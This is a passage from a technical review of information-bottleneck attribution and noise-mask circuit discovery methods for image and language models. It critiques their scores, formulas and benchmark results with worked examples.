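InputIBA, a later method from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the Gaussian noise but takes its reference from noisy pixels that it has matched to a deeper layer. For a pixel with value I, the reference has mean λ_GΛI + (1 − λ_GΛ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ_GΛ)σ, where λ_G is the mask for the noisy pixels and Λ is the final mask.

When λ_G is 0, this gives the ordinary score. For a pixel with z = 2 and Λ = 0.9, the score is 4.94 bits at λ_G = 0, 3.69 at 0.5, 1.05 at 0.9 and zero at 1. Keeping a pixel that the deeper layer has already marked as useful therefore adds very little to the score. The heatmap shows the final mask Λ, so it depends a good deal on the deeper layer, where InputIBA still uses the normal reference it was meant to replace.

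The new reference also depends on the image being explained, but the proof that L_I is an upper bound needs one reference for all images. With λ_G = 1, InputIBA's score is zero even if the final mask lets almost the whole pixel through, so the score cannot be an upper bound on the information that distinguishes this image from others in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues restrict themselves to explanations valid near one image, for which a local reference is reasonable, but the resulting scores in bits are not comparable with those of the original method. They also acknowledge in their appendix that the new reference still treats pixels as independent.

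InputIBA did better than IBA in a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, with an average area under the probability curve of 0.045 compared with 0.090. In a test that inserts those pixels first, where higher is better, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.713.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, try to do without an assumed reference. They add standard normal noise to the pixels and train a denoiser, a network that estimates the noise so that the original image can be recovered. If γ is the ratio of signal to noise and mmse(γ) is the smallest achievable mean squared error in recovering the image, then

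I = ½ ∫₀^γ mmse(γ′) dγ′

in nats. A pixel that is easy to predict from its neighbours leaves little error and therefore adds little information. For one standard normal activation the error is 1/(1 + γ), and at γ = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the integral gives exactly 0.5 bits instead of the bound of 0.64. For the correlated pair it gives 0.84. With an ideal denoiser, this approach would remove the need to assume a shape or independence for the activations. The noise itself would still be normal and independent in whichever coordinates the analyst chose.

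Chen and colleagues' published procedure does not quite do this. Their algorithm trains the denoiser on a single image, which it can learn to reproduce from pure noise. That leaves no uncertainty to measure, so the true information in that setting is zero. Their text defines the error over the whole distribution of images, so the printed algorithm may just be a simplification. Their heatmap formula also starts the integral at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 instead of 0. This omits half a bit for a normally distributed pixel and makes the score negative wherever there is more noise than signal.

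A separate network, not the denoiser, decides which pixels to keep. It sets the noise levels by minimising the classification loss plus β times the average logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. That penalty weights a predictable pixel in a plain sky the same as a surprising one. It also has no lower limit, so unless something restricts the network's output, adding more noise can always reduce the combined loss further, and the result depends on when training stops.

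Chen and colleagues report that a classifier needs less than 3 percent of an image's pixel values to reach the required confidence when their method picks them, compared with at least 13 percent for other methods. The test, which restores the highest-scoring values to an image of pure noise, closely resembles the task they used to fit the noise levels, so it somewhat favours their method.

### Bottlenecks in transformers

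A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and square patches in images. It keeps a list of activations for each token, and its attention layers move information between tokens. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied IBA to BERT, a text transformer with 12 layers. They kept the variance-matched noise and the normal reference, and added up the scores of all the activations at each token.

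They then removed the highest-scoring 11 percent of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell in the original network. On film reviews it fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for Integrated Gradients and 0.038 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. On news articles it fell by only 0.029, slightly less than for either of the other methods.

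These results come from a bottleneck after layer 9. On 1,000 film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave more meaningful scores than the others. Jiang and colleagues conclude that layers 8 and 9 seem to encode the most important information for the prediction. But the data processing inequality implies that layer 9 cannot contain more information about the answer than layer 1. The comparison must instead reflect how easily a noise mask can separate useful tokens from useless ones at each layer, and how well the noise model fits that layer.

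Scores are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. Jiang and colleagues note that tokens are still distinct at layer 1. By layer 9, attention has mixed them, so a high score for "liked" applies to everything the network has gathered at that position, some of which may come from other words. The scores also depend on β, and at 10⁻⁶ or below they performed about as well as the activations themselves with no bottleneck.

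Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, found a similar dependence on the layer in image transformers. For a photograph of someone holding a racket, the heatmap from an early layer highlighted the person, while heatmaps from deeper layers increasingly highlighted the racket. No layer was best overall, and each gave the best heatmap for a roughly equal share of the images.

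The CoIBA method therefore adds noise at several layers in a single run, from layer 4 to layer 12 in the medium-sized model ViT-B. Each token has one λ for all its activations in these layers. The noise still matches each layer's mean and variance. In the deletion test on ViT-B, where lower is better, CoIBA scored 13.01, compared with 17.23 for IBA at layer 6. In the insertion test, CoIBA scored 62.58, compared with 59.06 for IBA.

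Sharing one λ across a token's activations removes part of the dependence on coordinates, because multiplying them all by one number has the same effect before and after a rotation. The noise variances still depend on the coordinates. Hong and colleagues also tested this sharing on its own. It improved CoIBA throughout and improved ordinary IBA on images that the network classified with low confidence. Masking each activation separately may therefore do more harm than good in these networks.

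CoIBA simplifies the information term by counting only the first noisy layer. Hong and colleagues justify this by arguing that each further addition of noise lowers the information between successive layers. The correlated pair is a counterexample. With λ = 0.5, the first noisy layer carries 0.84 bits about the original pair. In this example, the next layer computes the difference of the two activations, rescaled to have variance 1 in the noiseless network, and adds matched noise with the same λ. This second noisy layer carries 0.95 bits about the first, because the independent noise at the first layer greatly enlarged the difference. Most of that information is about the noise that the first bottleneck added, not the photograph. Minimising the first term therefore does not necessarily control the later ones.

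IBA's guarantee about regions that score zero also applies to CoIBA, but only for the layers that receive noise. Attention in earlier layers may already have copied some of a token's information to other tokens.

β also needs checking here. According to the supplement to *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck*, ViT-B still correctly classified 98.8 percent of the images it originally got right with masks fitted at β = 1, but only 15.2 percent at β = 10. The main text and the supplement's discussion recommend 1, although the supplement's table of settings lists 10. Hong and colleagues used 10 for ordinary IBA, so the same β doesn't mean the same degree of compression in the two methods.

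### Image-text models and vanishing noise

CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores their match by the cosine of the angle between them. M2IB, which Wang, Rudner and Wilson proposed in 2023, adapts IBA to CLIP by replacing the class score with this match score. In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that M2IB's random noise makes its results vary from run to run, that M2IB depends heavily on β, and that a KL divergence cannot show that a feature counts against the match.

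The evidence on β is convincing. The experiments kept the parts of each image that M2IB scored highly and measured how far the match between image and caption fell. Lower values of this confidence drop are better. On Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned web images, the drop rose from 0.87 at β = 0.01 to 2.97 at β = 0.9 for images, and from 0.98 to 2.99 for the caption's words.

The same data also complicate the comparison between their own method, the Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB), and M2IB. In the main results on Conceptual Captions, the image confidence drop is 0.94 for NIB and 1.12 for M2IB. The main M2IB results are close to the appendix results at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 M2IB has a lower image confidence drop than NIB on all three datasets. NIB's advantage on captions is more robust. On Conceptual Captions, its caption confidence drop is 0.27, against 0.93 for M2IB at its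 best β.

In describing the earlier methods, Zhu and colleagues write that the mean and variance of the noise "can be arbitrarily specified". This is true in the sense that any independent noise limits information, but the calculations above show that the score changes with both. NIB itself uses

z̃(λ) = λz + ε

where z is the list of activations, ε is normal noise with mean zero and variance σ², and one λ applies to all activations. Zhu and colleagues show that an upper bound on the information grows with λ. They then let σ² go to zero to remove the randomness, and claim that a smaller λ still means less information.

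For one standard normal activation, the exact information is ½ log₂(1 + λ²/σ²). With σ = 0.1, this is 2.35 bits at λ = 0.5 and 3.33 bits at λ = 1. With σ = 0.001, it is 8.97 and 9.97 bits. Halving λ removes about one bit, however large the total. Without noise, both totals are infinite, and every λ above zero preserves all the information because dividing by λ recovers the activation exactly. The proof of the claim lets the two values of λ approach each other as the noise vanishes, so it does not cover two fixed values.

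This matters in practice for CLIP because its transformer blocks normalise each token's activations before attention, which almost completely cancels a factor λ common to all of them. The next attention layer therefore receives nearly the same input at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1.

What remains after the noise has gone is a formula for attribution. Zhu and colleagues integrate the gradient of the match as λ goes from 0 to 1. Since the derivative of λz with respect to λ is z, the score of activation i is

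A_i = z_i ∫₀¹ ∂f(λz)/∂z_i dλ

where f is the match computed from the activations by the rest of the network. This is Integrated Gradients applied to a hidden layer, with a path that starts from zero activations. The scores add up to f(z) − f(0), apart from errors in approximating the integral. They can be negative, they require no β, and they are the same in every run. These are useful properties, but the scores are in units of similarity, not bits. They also lack IBA's guarantee, since positive and negative gradients along the path can cancel and give a score of zero to an activation that the network needs.

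NIB still requires a choice of layer. On ImageNet, its image confidence drop was lowest at layer 3 (0.69) and rose to 0.90 at layer 9, while its caption confidence drop fell from 2.37 to 0.42. The scores also depend on the number of steps in the approximation. More steps should bring the sum closer to the integral, but on Conceptual Captions the caption confidence drop worsened from 0.21 with 5 steps to 0.47 with 20.

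The choice of noise has become a choice of baseline, the point from which the path starts. If Zhu and colleagues had kept IBA's formula, λz + (1 − λ)ε, with noise centred on each activation's mean, shrinking the noise would have left a path from the mean instead of from zero. For example, if the output is the sum of the activations and one of them has mean 2, its values of 0, 2 and 4 score 0, 2 and 4 from a zero baseline, but −2, 0 and 2 from the mean. A silent unit therefore contributes nothing when the baseline is zero, but counts against the output when the baseline is the mean. In IBA, whether a silent unit scored more or less than an average one also depended on the mean of the noise.

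## Finding circuits in language models with noise masks

Noise masks can score the regions of a photograph or the components of a language model. Each component of a transformer takes its input from the residual stream, which is the list of activations for each token, and adds its output back to the stream. The main components are attention heads, several of which make up each attention layer, and MLPs, which process one token at a time.

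A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. Researchers usually look for circuits with activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs of the model. The first run processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one component's activation from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component is probably important for the answer. Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give very different results (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

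Patching every component separately is slow in a large model. ACDC automates patching by working backwards through the network and dropping each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set tolerance. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) object in *IBCircuit* that patching treats components as independent, even though a circuit works as a whole. They also object that researchers have to design new corrupted activations for every task. Their method instead fits noise masks to all the components at once.

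### One mask for each head or connection

IBCircuit mixes each attention head's output with noise in the same way as IBA. The noise is normally distributed, with the mean and variance of that head's output over a batch of prompts. IBA fits a separate λ to every activation for a single photograph, while IBCircuit fits one λ per head for a whole task, which makes 144 for GPT-2 small.

A second version of IBCircuit masks the connections between components. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. This version gives each term in that sum its own λ, so a head's output can reach one later component intact and another mostly replaced by noise.

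The method then minimises the KL divergence between the full model's output and the noisy model's output, plus β times an information penalty. The penalty is meant to be the average of the KL scores that IBA uses for single activations. The method needs no labels because the output term measures how closely the noisy model matches the full model, whether or not the full model is right. It trains all the masks together, for 1,300 epochs when masking heads and 3,000 when masking connections.

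Joint fitting has an advantage when components can replace one another. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone may change nothing, so a method that tests them separately could drop both. A joint fit has to keep at least one of them, although the choice may be arbitrary. But Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that learning masks is a non-convex optimisation, which may settle on a suboptimal solution, and that it needs one parameter for every candidate connection.

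In the last step, the analyst chooses a number k and keeps the k heads or connections with the largest λ. The score in bits therefore affects the ranking only through the penalty. Thresholding also changes the network, because the final circuit completely excludes a head just below the cut-off, even though that head may have passed on much of its signal during fitting.

### Results on GPT-2

Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on two tasks that earlier researchers had analysed by hand. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

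The main measure for IOI is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. For Greater-Than, it is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The table summarises the results on GPT-2 small.

| Test | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the heads in the known circuit | Better than the baselines | Worse than ACDC |
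| Circuits with few heads | Better than the baselines | Worse than ACDC |
| Circuits with many heads | Lower logit difference above 90 heads | Similar to ACDC above 70 heads |
| Circuits of connections | Better than ACDC and EAP | Better than ACDC and EAP |

The baselines for heads were ACDC, attribution patching (the version of EAP for whole components) and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that switches each head on or off. On IOI, IBCircuit had a lower logit difference with more than 90 heads, but this may not matter much, since the logit difference was still around 4 and the output stayed closer to the full model's.

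Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because the task has no single right answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version that masks connections did well on the same task. Its circuits kept the difference in probability above 50 percent and the output divergence below 0.15 even with very few connections.

They also ran the connection version on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million connections. The method's circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 connections (roughly 1 to 3 percent of the total) had a better logit difference on IOI than EAP's. It can therefore run on a model about ten times larger than GPT-2 small, though GPT-2 XL is still small by current standards.

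Removing the output term made the method much worse at recovering the known IOI circuit, while removing the information penalty made it only slightly worse. Without the penalty, the output term is lowest when every λ is close to 1 and almost no noise remains, so the ranking must depend on which masks the optimiser had raised furthest when it stopped. Most of the useful ranking on this task therefore seems to come from the output term rather than from measuring information.

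The choice of penalty mattered more on Greater-Than. Bian and colleagues replaced IBCircuit's penalty with the one from subnetwork probing, which increases with the probability that a mask is not zero. This version matched IBCircuit only below 20 heads and was clearly worse above that.

Bian and colleagues also tried hard-concrete masks, which are random during fitting and often take the values 0 or 1 exactly. These gave better Greater-Than probabilities for circuits with fewer than about 45 heads, and IBCircuit did better for larger ones. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the rest of the discussion only makes sense in this order.) They set aside the smaller circuits because the outputs of those circuits were far from the full model's under every method. They take the result as support for Gaussian noise, but they describe a change to the mask, not to the noise. None of their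 experiments varies the mean, scale or shape of the noise.

Since IBCircuit uses one set of masks for every prompt, it also can't show whether different prompts rely on different components. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) illustrate this problem in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using gradient-based discovery on Llama-3.1-8B. They measure faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit ablated. A circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, and it contained connections from the circuits found for each task separately. A single circuit can therefore score well on a dataset while combining two different mechanisms.

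### The printed information penalty

The derivation of the penalty starts correctly. For one component, Bian and colleagues obtain IBA's formula for a single activation, with z defined in the same way. The average over n components should therefore be

(1/n) Σ [ −ln(1 − λᵢ) + ((1 − λᵢ)² − 1)/2 + λᵢ²zᵢ²/2 ]

Both the main text and the appendix instead give

−(ln A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/(2n), with A = −Σ(1 − λᵢ) and B = Σ λᵢzᵢ

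This is a different quantity. It replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, and that sum is negative, so it has no real logarithm. It also replaces two sums of squares with squared sums and subtracts 1 once instead of once per component. The meaning of n also changes, from the number of components in the main text to the number of data points in the appendix.

Dropping the minus sign from A does not fix the formula. For two heads with λ = 0.5, one at z = 2 and the other at z = −2, the correct average is 1.18 bits, but the printed formula gives zero because A is 1 and the two deviations cancel in B. If noise replaces both heads completely, the correct value is zero, but the printed formula gives 0.58 bits.

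For 144 heads, the terms in A would be smallest when the values of 1 − λ add up to 1, which means an average λ of about 0.993, so that part of the penalty would favour keeping almost everything. In the experiments, however, a larger weight on the penalty led to a smaller average λ, as it would with the correct sum. The mistake may therefore be only in the paper and not in the software. Checking the released code could settle this. The printed formula alone is no reason to think that the reported circuits are wrong.

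A smaller problem is that the bound for the output term holds trivially. Bian and colleagues state that the information between the output and the circuit is at least minus the average of an output divergence and an entropy. Neither of these can be negative, so the bound is never positive, while mutual information is always at least zero. The output term still makes sense as an objective, since a tighter bound would differ from it only by a constant, but its value doesn't measure how many bits the circuit carries.

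### Noise as a replacement

Bian and colleagues present IBCircuit as a way to avoid the "tedious" design of corrupted activations. It saves work because fitting the masks requires only ordinary prompts for the task. But the noise is itself a substitute activation with a mean, a scale and a shape. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) lists noise as one kind of ablation, alongside setting activations to zero and taking them from an altered prompt.

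The choice can determine which head appears more important. Suppose the model's output is the sum of two heads' outputs. Across a task's prompts, head A's output has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and head B's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average squared error in the model's output when one head is fully replaced.

| Replacement | Error from replacing A | Error from replacing B |
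|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25.01 | 1 |
| The head's mean | 0.01 | 1 |
| Noise with the head's mean and variance | 0.02 | 2 |
| The head's output on another random prompt | 0.02 | 2 |

Head A supplies a nearly constant 5, which the model needs, and head B supplies nearly everything that differs between prompts. Replacing their outputs with zero makes A seem far more important than B, and the other three replacements do the reverse. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. IBCircuit's noise is a reasonable alternative, but it also affects which heads seem important. Its mean and variance come from prompts for the task, so replacing a head that does the same necessary thing on every prompt has almost no effect.

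The last two rows agree because the example treats each head's output as a single number. A real head outputs many numbers, and drawing noise separately for each would break the relations between them. If two of these numbers always have the same sign, independent noise with mean zero gives them opposite signs half the time. Using the same head's output on another prompt instead would keep the signs equal. This is the problem of correlated activations again, but here it also affects how later components behave, not just the number of bits.

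To test a circuit, Bian and colleagues replace the activations of the heads outside it with activations drawn at random from a corrupted dataset. For IOI, they change the names in the prompts to arbitrary ones. For Greater-Than, they change the last two digits of the starting year to 01. The method's good results are more convincing because the circuits still work under a replacement that wasn't used to fit the masks.

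It also means that the fitting and the test measure different things about a head. On the Greater-Than task, activations from a prompt whose year ends in 01 push the model towards years before the real starting year, while noise centred on the head's mean has no such consistent direction. Replacing the activations of a head that seemed dispensable under noise could therefore lower performance in the test, which may contribute to the weak results with few heads.

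### Evidence that replacements change the result

The closest evidence about Gaussian noise comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), who compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One method adds noise to the embeddings of key tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent those tokens at the model's input. The noise has three times the embeddings' usual standard deviation. The other method replaces the tokens with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum".

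On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model retrieves facts. The peak was hardly noticeable with token replacement. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored.

The two corruptions also detected different heads for IOI in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if restoring it had an effect at least two standard deviations from the average. Measured by the probability of the right name, token replacement detected one of the three main heads that copy the name into the answer, and noise detected none. Noise detected one of the two heads that notice a repeated name, and token replacement detected neither. All the detected heads belonged to the known circuit, but both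 corruptions missed much of it. The results also depended on which token Zhang and Nanda corrupted. Corrupting the second mention of the subject missed most of the copying heads, while corrupting the indirect object and the first mention of the subject usually revealed all three.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states it never reaches in ordinary use. On clean prompts, 58 percent of the copying heads' attention went to the right name. With noise, 26 percent went to the right name and 21 percent to the wrong one, whereas token replacement preserved the usual pattern with the names swapped. Restoring the heads that direct the copying heads recovered all of the logit difference after token replacement, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another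 model, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

IBCircuit's noise is milder than the noise Zhang and Nanda studied. It has the same standard deviation as the activations it replaces, and it enters at the components' outputs instead of only at the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda's figures therefore don't apply directly to IBCircuit. Their explanation may still apply, since adding noise to many components at once can create combinations of activations that the model never produces.

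*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's activation can harm the model's output. Deletion removes information about the input that later components need. Spoofing adds misleading information, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one or something it has never encountered. A measure of the component's contribution should count only the harm from deletion.

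They replace the component with whichever constant harms the output least on average. They prove that no other replacement independent of the input can do better, even a random one, because the average loss over random values can't be lower than the loss for the best single value. At λ = 0, IBCircuit's noise is a random replacement of this kind. In the table above, replacing head B with its mean gives an error of 1 and replacing it with noise gives 2, so half of the error in the second case comes from the noise itself.

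On IOI in GPT-2 small, the loss under the best constant was typically 11 percent of the loss under zero, 33 percent of that under the mean, and 18 percent of that under a value from another prompt. By this account, most of the harm from common ablations is spoofing. The ranking of components also depended on the ablation. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from carefully matched prompts with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero, about 0.83 for the mean and for values from another prompt, and 0.91 for the best constant.

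Li and Janson also fitted masks to connections, much as IBCircuit does, but mixed each activation with a learned constant instead of noise. Without noise, any mask above zero preserves all the information, as in NIB, so a penalty on bits would be useless. They penalised the number of connections instead. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the loss was 32 percent lower with learned constants than with values from matched prompts, 62 percent lower than with means, and 88 percent lower than with values from other prompts.

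The choice of replacement also changed how the circuit that researchers had found by hand compared with optimised ones. With the best constants, optimised circuits of the same size had 29 percent lower loss on IOI than the hand-found circuit. With the other replacements, optimised circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found one had 84 to 85 percent lower loss. Bian and colleagues use hand-found circuits as the right answer when they test whether IBCircuit recovers known heads, so their test also depends on earlier choices about replacement.

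*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has since included learned constants as an option. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the amplitude of Gaussian noise on GPT-2 small's token embeddings from 0.01 to 5, and the circuits found by a gradient-based method were not robust to this change. In the same study's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, patching from altered prompts gave a circuit of 16 connections on one task, while replacement by the mean gave one of 28. The reported overlap of 0.571 matches 16/28, so the larger circuit must contain the smaller one. On another task, the two circuits differed by one connection.

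*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies how protein language models detect repeated sequences, reports a similar pattern of nested circuits. Substituting biologically similar amino acids in the input gave circuits that were largely contained in the bigger circuits found with other alterations. The paper concludes that the choice of alteration affects how compact a circuit is more than which mechanism it contains. If this holds more widely, the exact list of components would depend on the alteration, but a core of them might not.

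Some conclusions, however, change with the replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. Circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own group in every model when the replacement was activations from other inputs. The advantage was not significant in any model with mean replacement, and it vanished with zero replacement. The comparison is imperfect, because in the larger models the components shared by all the circuits scored close to zero under mean replacement. But a researcher who tried only one replacement could mistake its effect for specialisation in the model.

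Large effects are more likely to persist when the replacement values change. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results of ablating the 0.1 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B most associated with language. Accuracy on language tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points when the replacement values came from misleading prompts, and by 6.2 points when they were means. Accuracy on other tasks fell by less than one point either way. The size of the effect depended heavily on the replacement, but both replacements mainly affected language tasks. Both ablations used the same neurons, though, so this result doesn't show that a search based on a different replacement would have selected them.

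## What a bottleneck score shows about which components matter

The bottleneck score of a component, such as an image region or an attention head, can seem to support four different claims:

- The component carries information about the answer.
- The network uses the component when it runs normally.
- The rest of the network can produce the answer without it.
- The output would change if someone removed it.

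A unit can carry information about the class that the network doesn't use, as when all the unit's outgoing weights are zero. The effect of removing a component depends on the value that replaces its output, because the next layer still receives a number.

IBA and IBCircuit replace many components with matched noise at once and test whether the rest of the network can still produce the answer. If it can, a zero score means that the network can do without that component while noise also replaces the other low-scoring ones.

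Replacing a component alone can have a different effect from replacing it together with others. Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever P + Q − R is positive. Q and R have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset, but on one photograph P is 3 and both Q and R are 4. If noise replaces Q and R together, the sum is still positive 98 percent of the time, so a mask can give both a score of zero. If noise replaces only Q, it no longer cancels R, and the sum is positive only 16 percent of the time.

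A positive score supports only a limited claim about removing a component. If the optimisation has converged and λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, slightly reducing λ raises the classification loss by β times the resulting drop in the score. The component therefore helps the network while the other components are at their fitted noise levels. It may not matter in the intact network, and the effect can be tiny. With k = 400,000 activations and β = 10/k, one nat of score corresponds to a change of 0.000025 in the loss.

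In practice the optimisation stops after 10 steps, and components that have no effect also get positive scores. Khakzar and colleagues tested this by generating two patches of pixels on an image of random noise. One patch raised the network's output for a class, and they optimised the other to have no effect on that output, with or without the first patch present. Across 1,000 images, IBA gave the ineffective patch 21 percent of the total score, compared with 13.5 percent for Grad-CAM and 70 percent for Guided Backpropagation. IBA's share rose to about 31 percent when the bottleneck was in either of the first two stages of the network.

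### Two identical components

Suppose two activations, A and B, are always equal. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset, and both equal 2 for a given photograph. In the next layer, one unit switches on if A exceeds 1 and another if B exceeds 1. The network answers "dog" if at least one of these units is on. In the intact network both units are on, so A and B both contribute to the answer. The table compares two possible masks, scored with IBA's formula.

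| Mask | Probability of "dog" | Score of A (bits) | Score of B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75 for A, 0 for B | 0.98 | 2.95 | 0 |
| λ = 0.6 for both | 0.90 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The uneven mask gives a higher probability of the right answer and a lower total score, so it does better on the objective. B then scores zero, although the network uses it and it carries the same information as A. The opposite mask would do equally well, so the random noise drawn during fitting may determine which copy scores zero.

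The objective has no reason to keep both copies, because

I(A,B;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y|A)

and the last term is zero when B merely repeats A. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses this identity to explain how compression can drop a redundant factor without losing information about the target. This is desirable in a compressed representation, but it is misleading in a list of what the network uses.

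Replacing components one at a time would make both copies look unimportant, as it would with two attention heads that do the same job. Replacing both copies together, however, lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.29. Khakzar and colleagues note that repeated features make any removal-based definition of importance ambiguous, and that one might prefer to give each copy equal credit.

A bottleneck does share the credit between duplicates in some networks. Suppose A and B are duplicates and the next layer simply adds them. With λ = 0.75 for A and 0 for B, the signal in the sum is 1.5 and the total score is 2.95 bits. With λ = 0.375 for both, the signal is also 1.5, but the noise is smaller and the total score is 1.29 bits. Sharing lowers the total because each component's score rises more and more steeply as λ increases. The result for duplicates therefore depends on how later layers combine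 them.

Khakzar and colleagues also tested duplicates in a network trained on ImageNet. They generated two patches such that either one alone gave the same output as both together, then measured the correlation between the patches' total scores across images. The correlation was −0.22 for IBA and −0.68 for Extremal Perturbations, which searches for the smallest region of the image that preserves the output. When one patch scored higher, the other tended to score lower, so both methods tend to favour one patch, but IBA does so much less consistently.

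The correlation was 0.70 for Guided Backpropagation, but this probably doesn't show that the method is fair. In the other experiment, it gave most of its score to the ineffective patch, so it seems to highlight whatever is present, whether or not it has an effect.

### A component that hardly varies

Matched noise can also hide the importance of a component that is nearly constant, like head A in the previous section. Suppose an activation C has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.01 across the dataset, another activation D varies between −3 and 3, and the network answers "dog" if C + D exceeds 10. Matched noise replaces C with a number that is almost always between 9.97 and 10.03, which changes the answer only when D is very close to zero. The mask can therefore discard C with almost no effect on the network's answers, and C scores zero. Setting C to zero instead would keep C + D from ever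 exceeding 3, so the network would never answer "dog".

Both C and the discarded copy B score zero, but they differ in other ways.

| Claim | Copy B | Constant C |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about the answer | Yes | Almost none |
| The intact network uses it | Yes | Yes |
| The rest is enough if matched noise replaces it | Yes | Yes, except when D is near zero |
| The output changes if someone sets it to zero | No | Yes, whenever the answer was "dog" |

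The two replacements for C test different things. Matched noise removes only what distinguishes one photograph from another, and C plays no part in why the network classified this photograph differently from the rest. Setting C to zero also removes what all the photographs have in common, so an engineer who deleted C from the network would have to add 10 to the sum in the next layer to compensate.

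### The conditions of the zero-score guarantee

Schulz and colleagues' guarantee for zero scores holds only if the score is exactly zero and the output stays the same when the noise is added. It applies only to the one image and the one fitted mask that produced the score.

Scores close to zero can add up. If 100,000 activations in a region were all copies of one value, then at λ = 0.007 each would score only about 0.0001 bits on average, but together they would carry about 1.2 bits about that value. Their scores would total about 10 bits, which is a clear warning that the region may matter. Real activations are less alike, but an analyst should still add up the scores in a region before treating it as unused.

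The network's output after the fit often differs from its original output. Schulz and colleagues report that the network then usually gives the target class a probability close to 1. Suppose the intact network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a dog and a cat, and replacing the cat with noise raises this to 0.99. The cat scores zero, and the network doesn't need it to predict "dog". But the intact network was using the cat as evidence against "dog", so removing it changes the output considerably.

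This illustrates Zhu and colleagues' objection that such scores can't show evidence against an answer. In one of their examples, M2IB makes the opposite mistake by highlighting a cat's face when the target is a dog.

The mask can also supply part of the answer, because the optimiser uses the correct label. The rise in ResNet-50's accuracy at β = 10/k implies that for at least 22 percent of images, the network gave the correct answer only with a mask chosen to produce it. The remaining activations were enough in those cases only because the optimiser used the label to select which evidence to suppress. Fitting the mask to the network's original output probabilities, much as IBCircuit does, would better test what that output requires.

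The guarantee covers only one image, so a region that scores zero in a thousand photographs may be decisive in the next. If two components each score zero in half of the images, an analyst still can't conclude that the network could do without both. A circuit method that fits one mask to a whole dataset has a related weakness, because a good average can hide a few prompts for which the output breaks down.

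The same caution applies to separate runs on one image. Schulz and colleagues warn about photographs with several objects of one class, but they also write that even with a single object, heatmaps "may vary slightly due to the randomness of the optimization process". Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation to the sampled noise, which they say creates many local optima.

With the copies A and B, one run could correctly show that B is unnecessary, and another that A is. But listing both as unnecessary would be wrong, since the network needs at least one of them. Averaging the two heatmaps would give both copies a positive score and hide that either one is enough. It is more informative to keep the runs separate, then replace every component that scored zero in any run and check whether the output is preserved.

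### What the benchmarks test

Benchmark results can't settle which of the four claims a score supports, because different benchmarks test different claims. Bounding boxes test whether high scores fall on the object, not whether the network uses those areas, and Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that a box may contain irrelevant areas, especially if the object isn't rectangular. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a correct heatmap would fail a test that expected it to highlight both.

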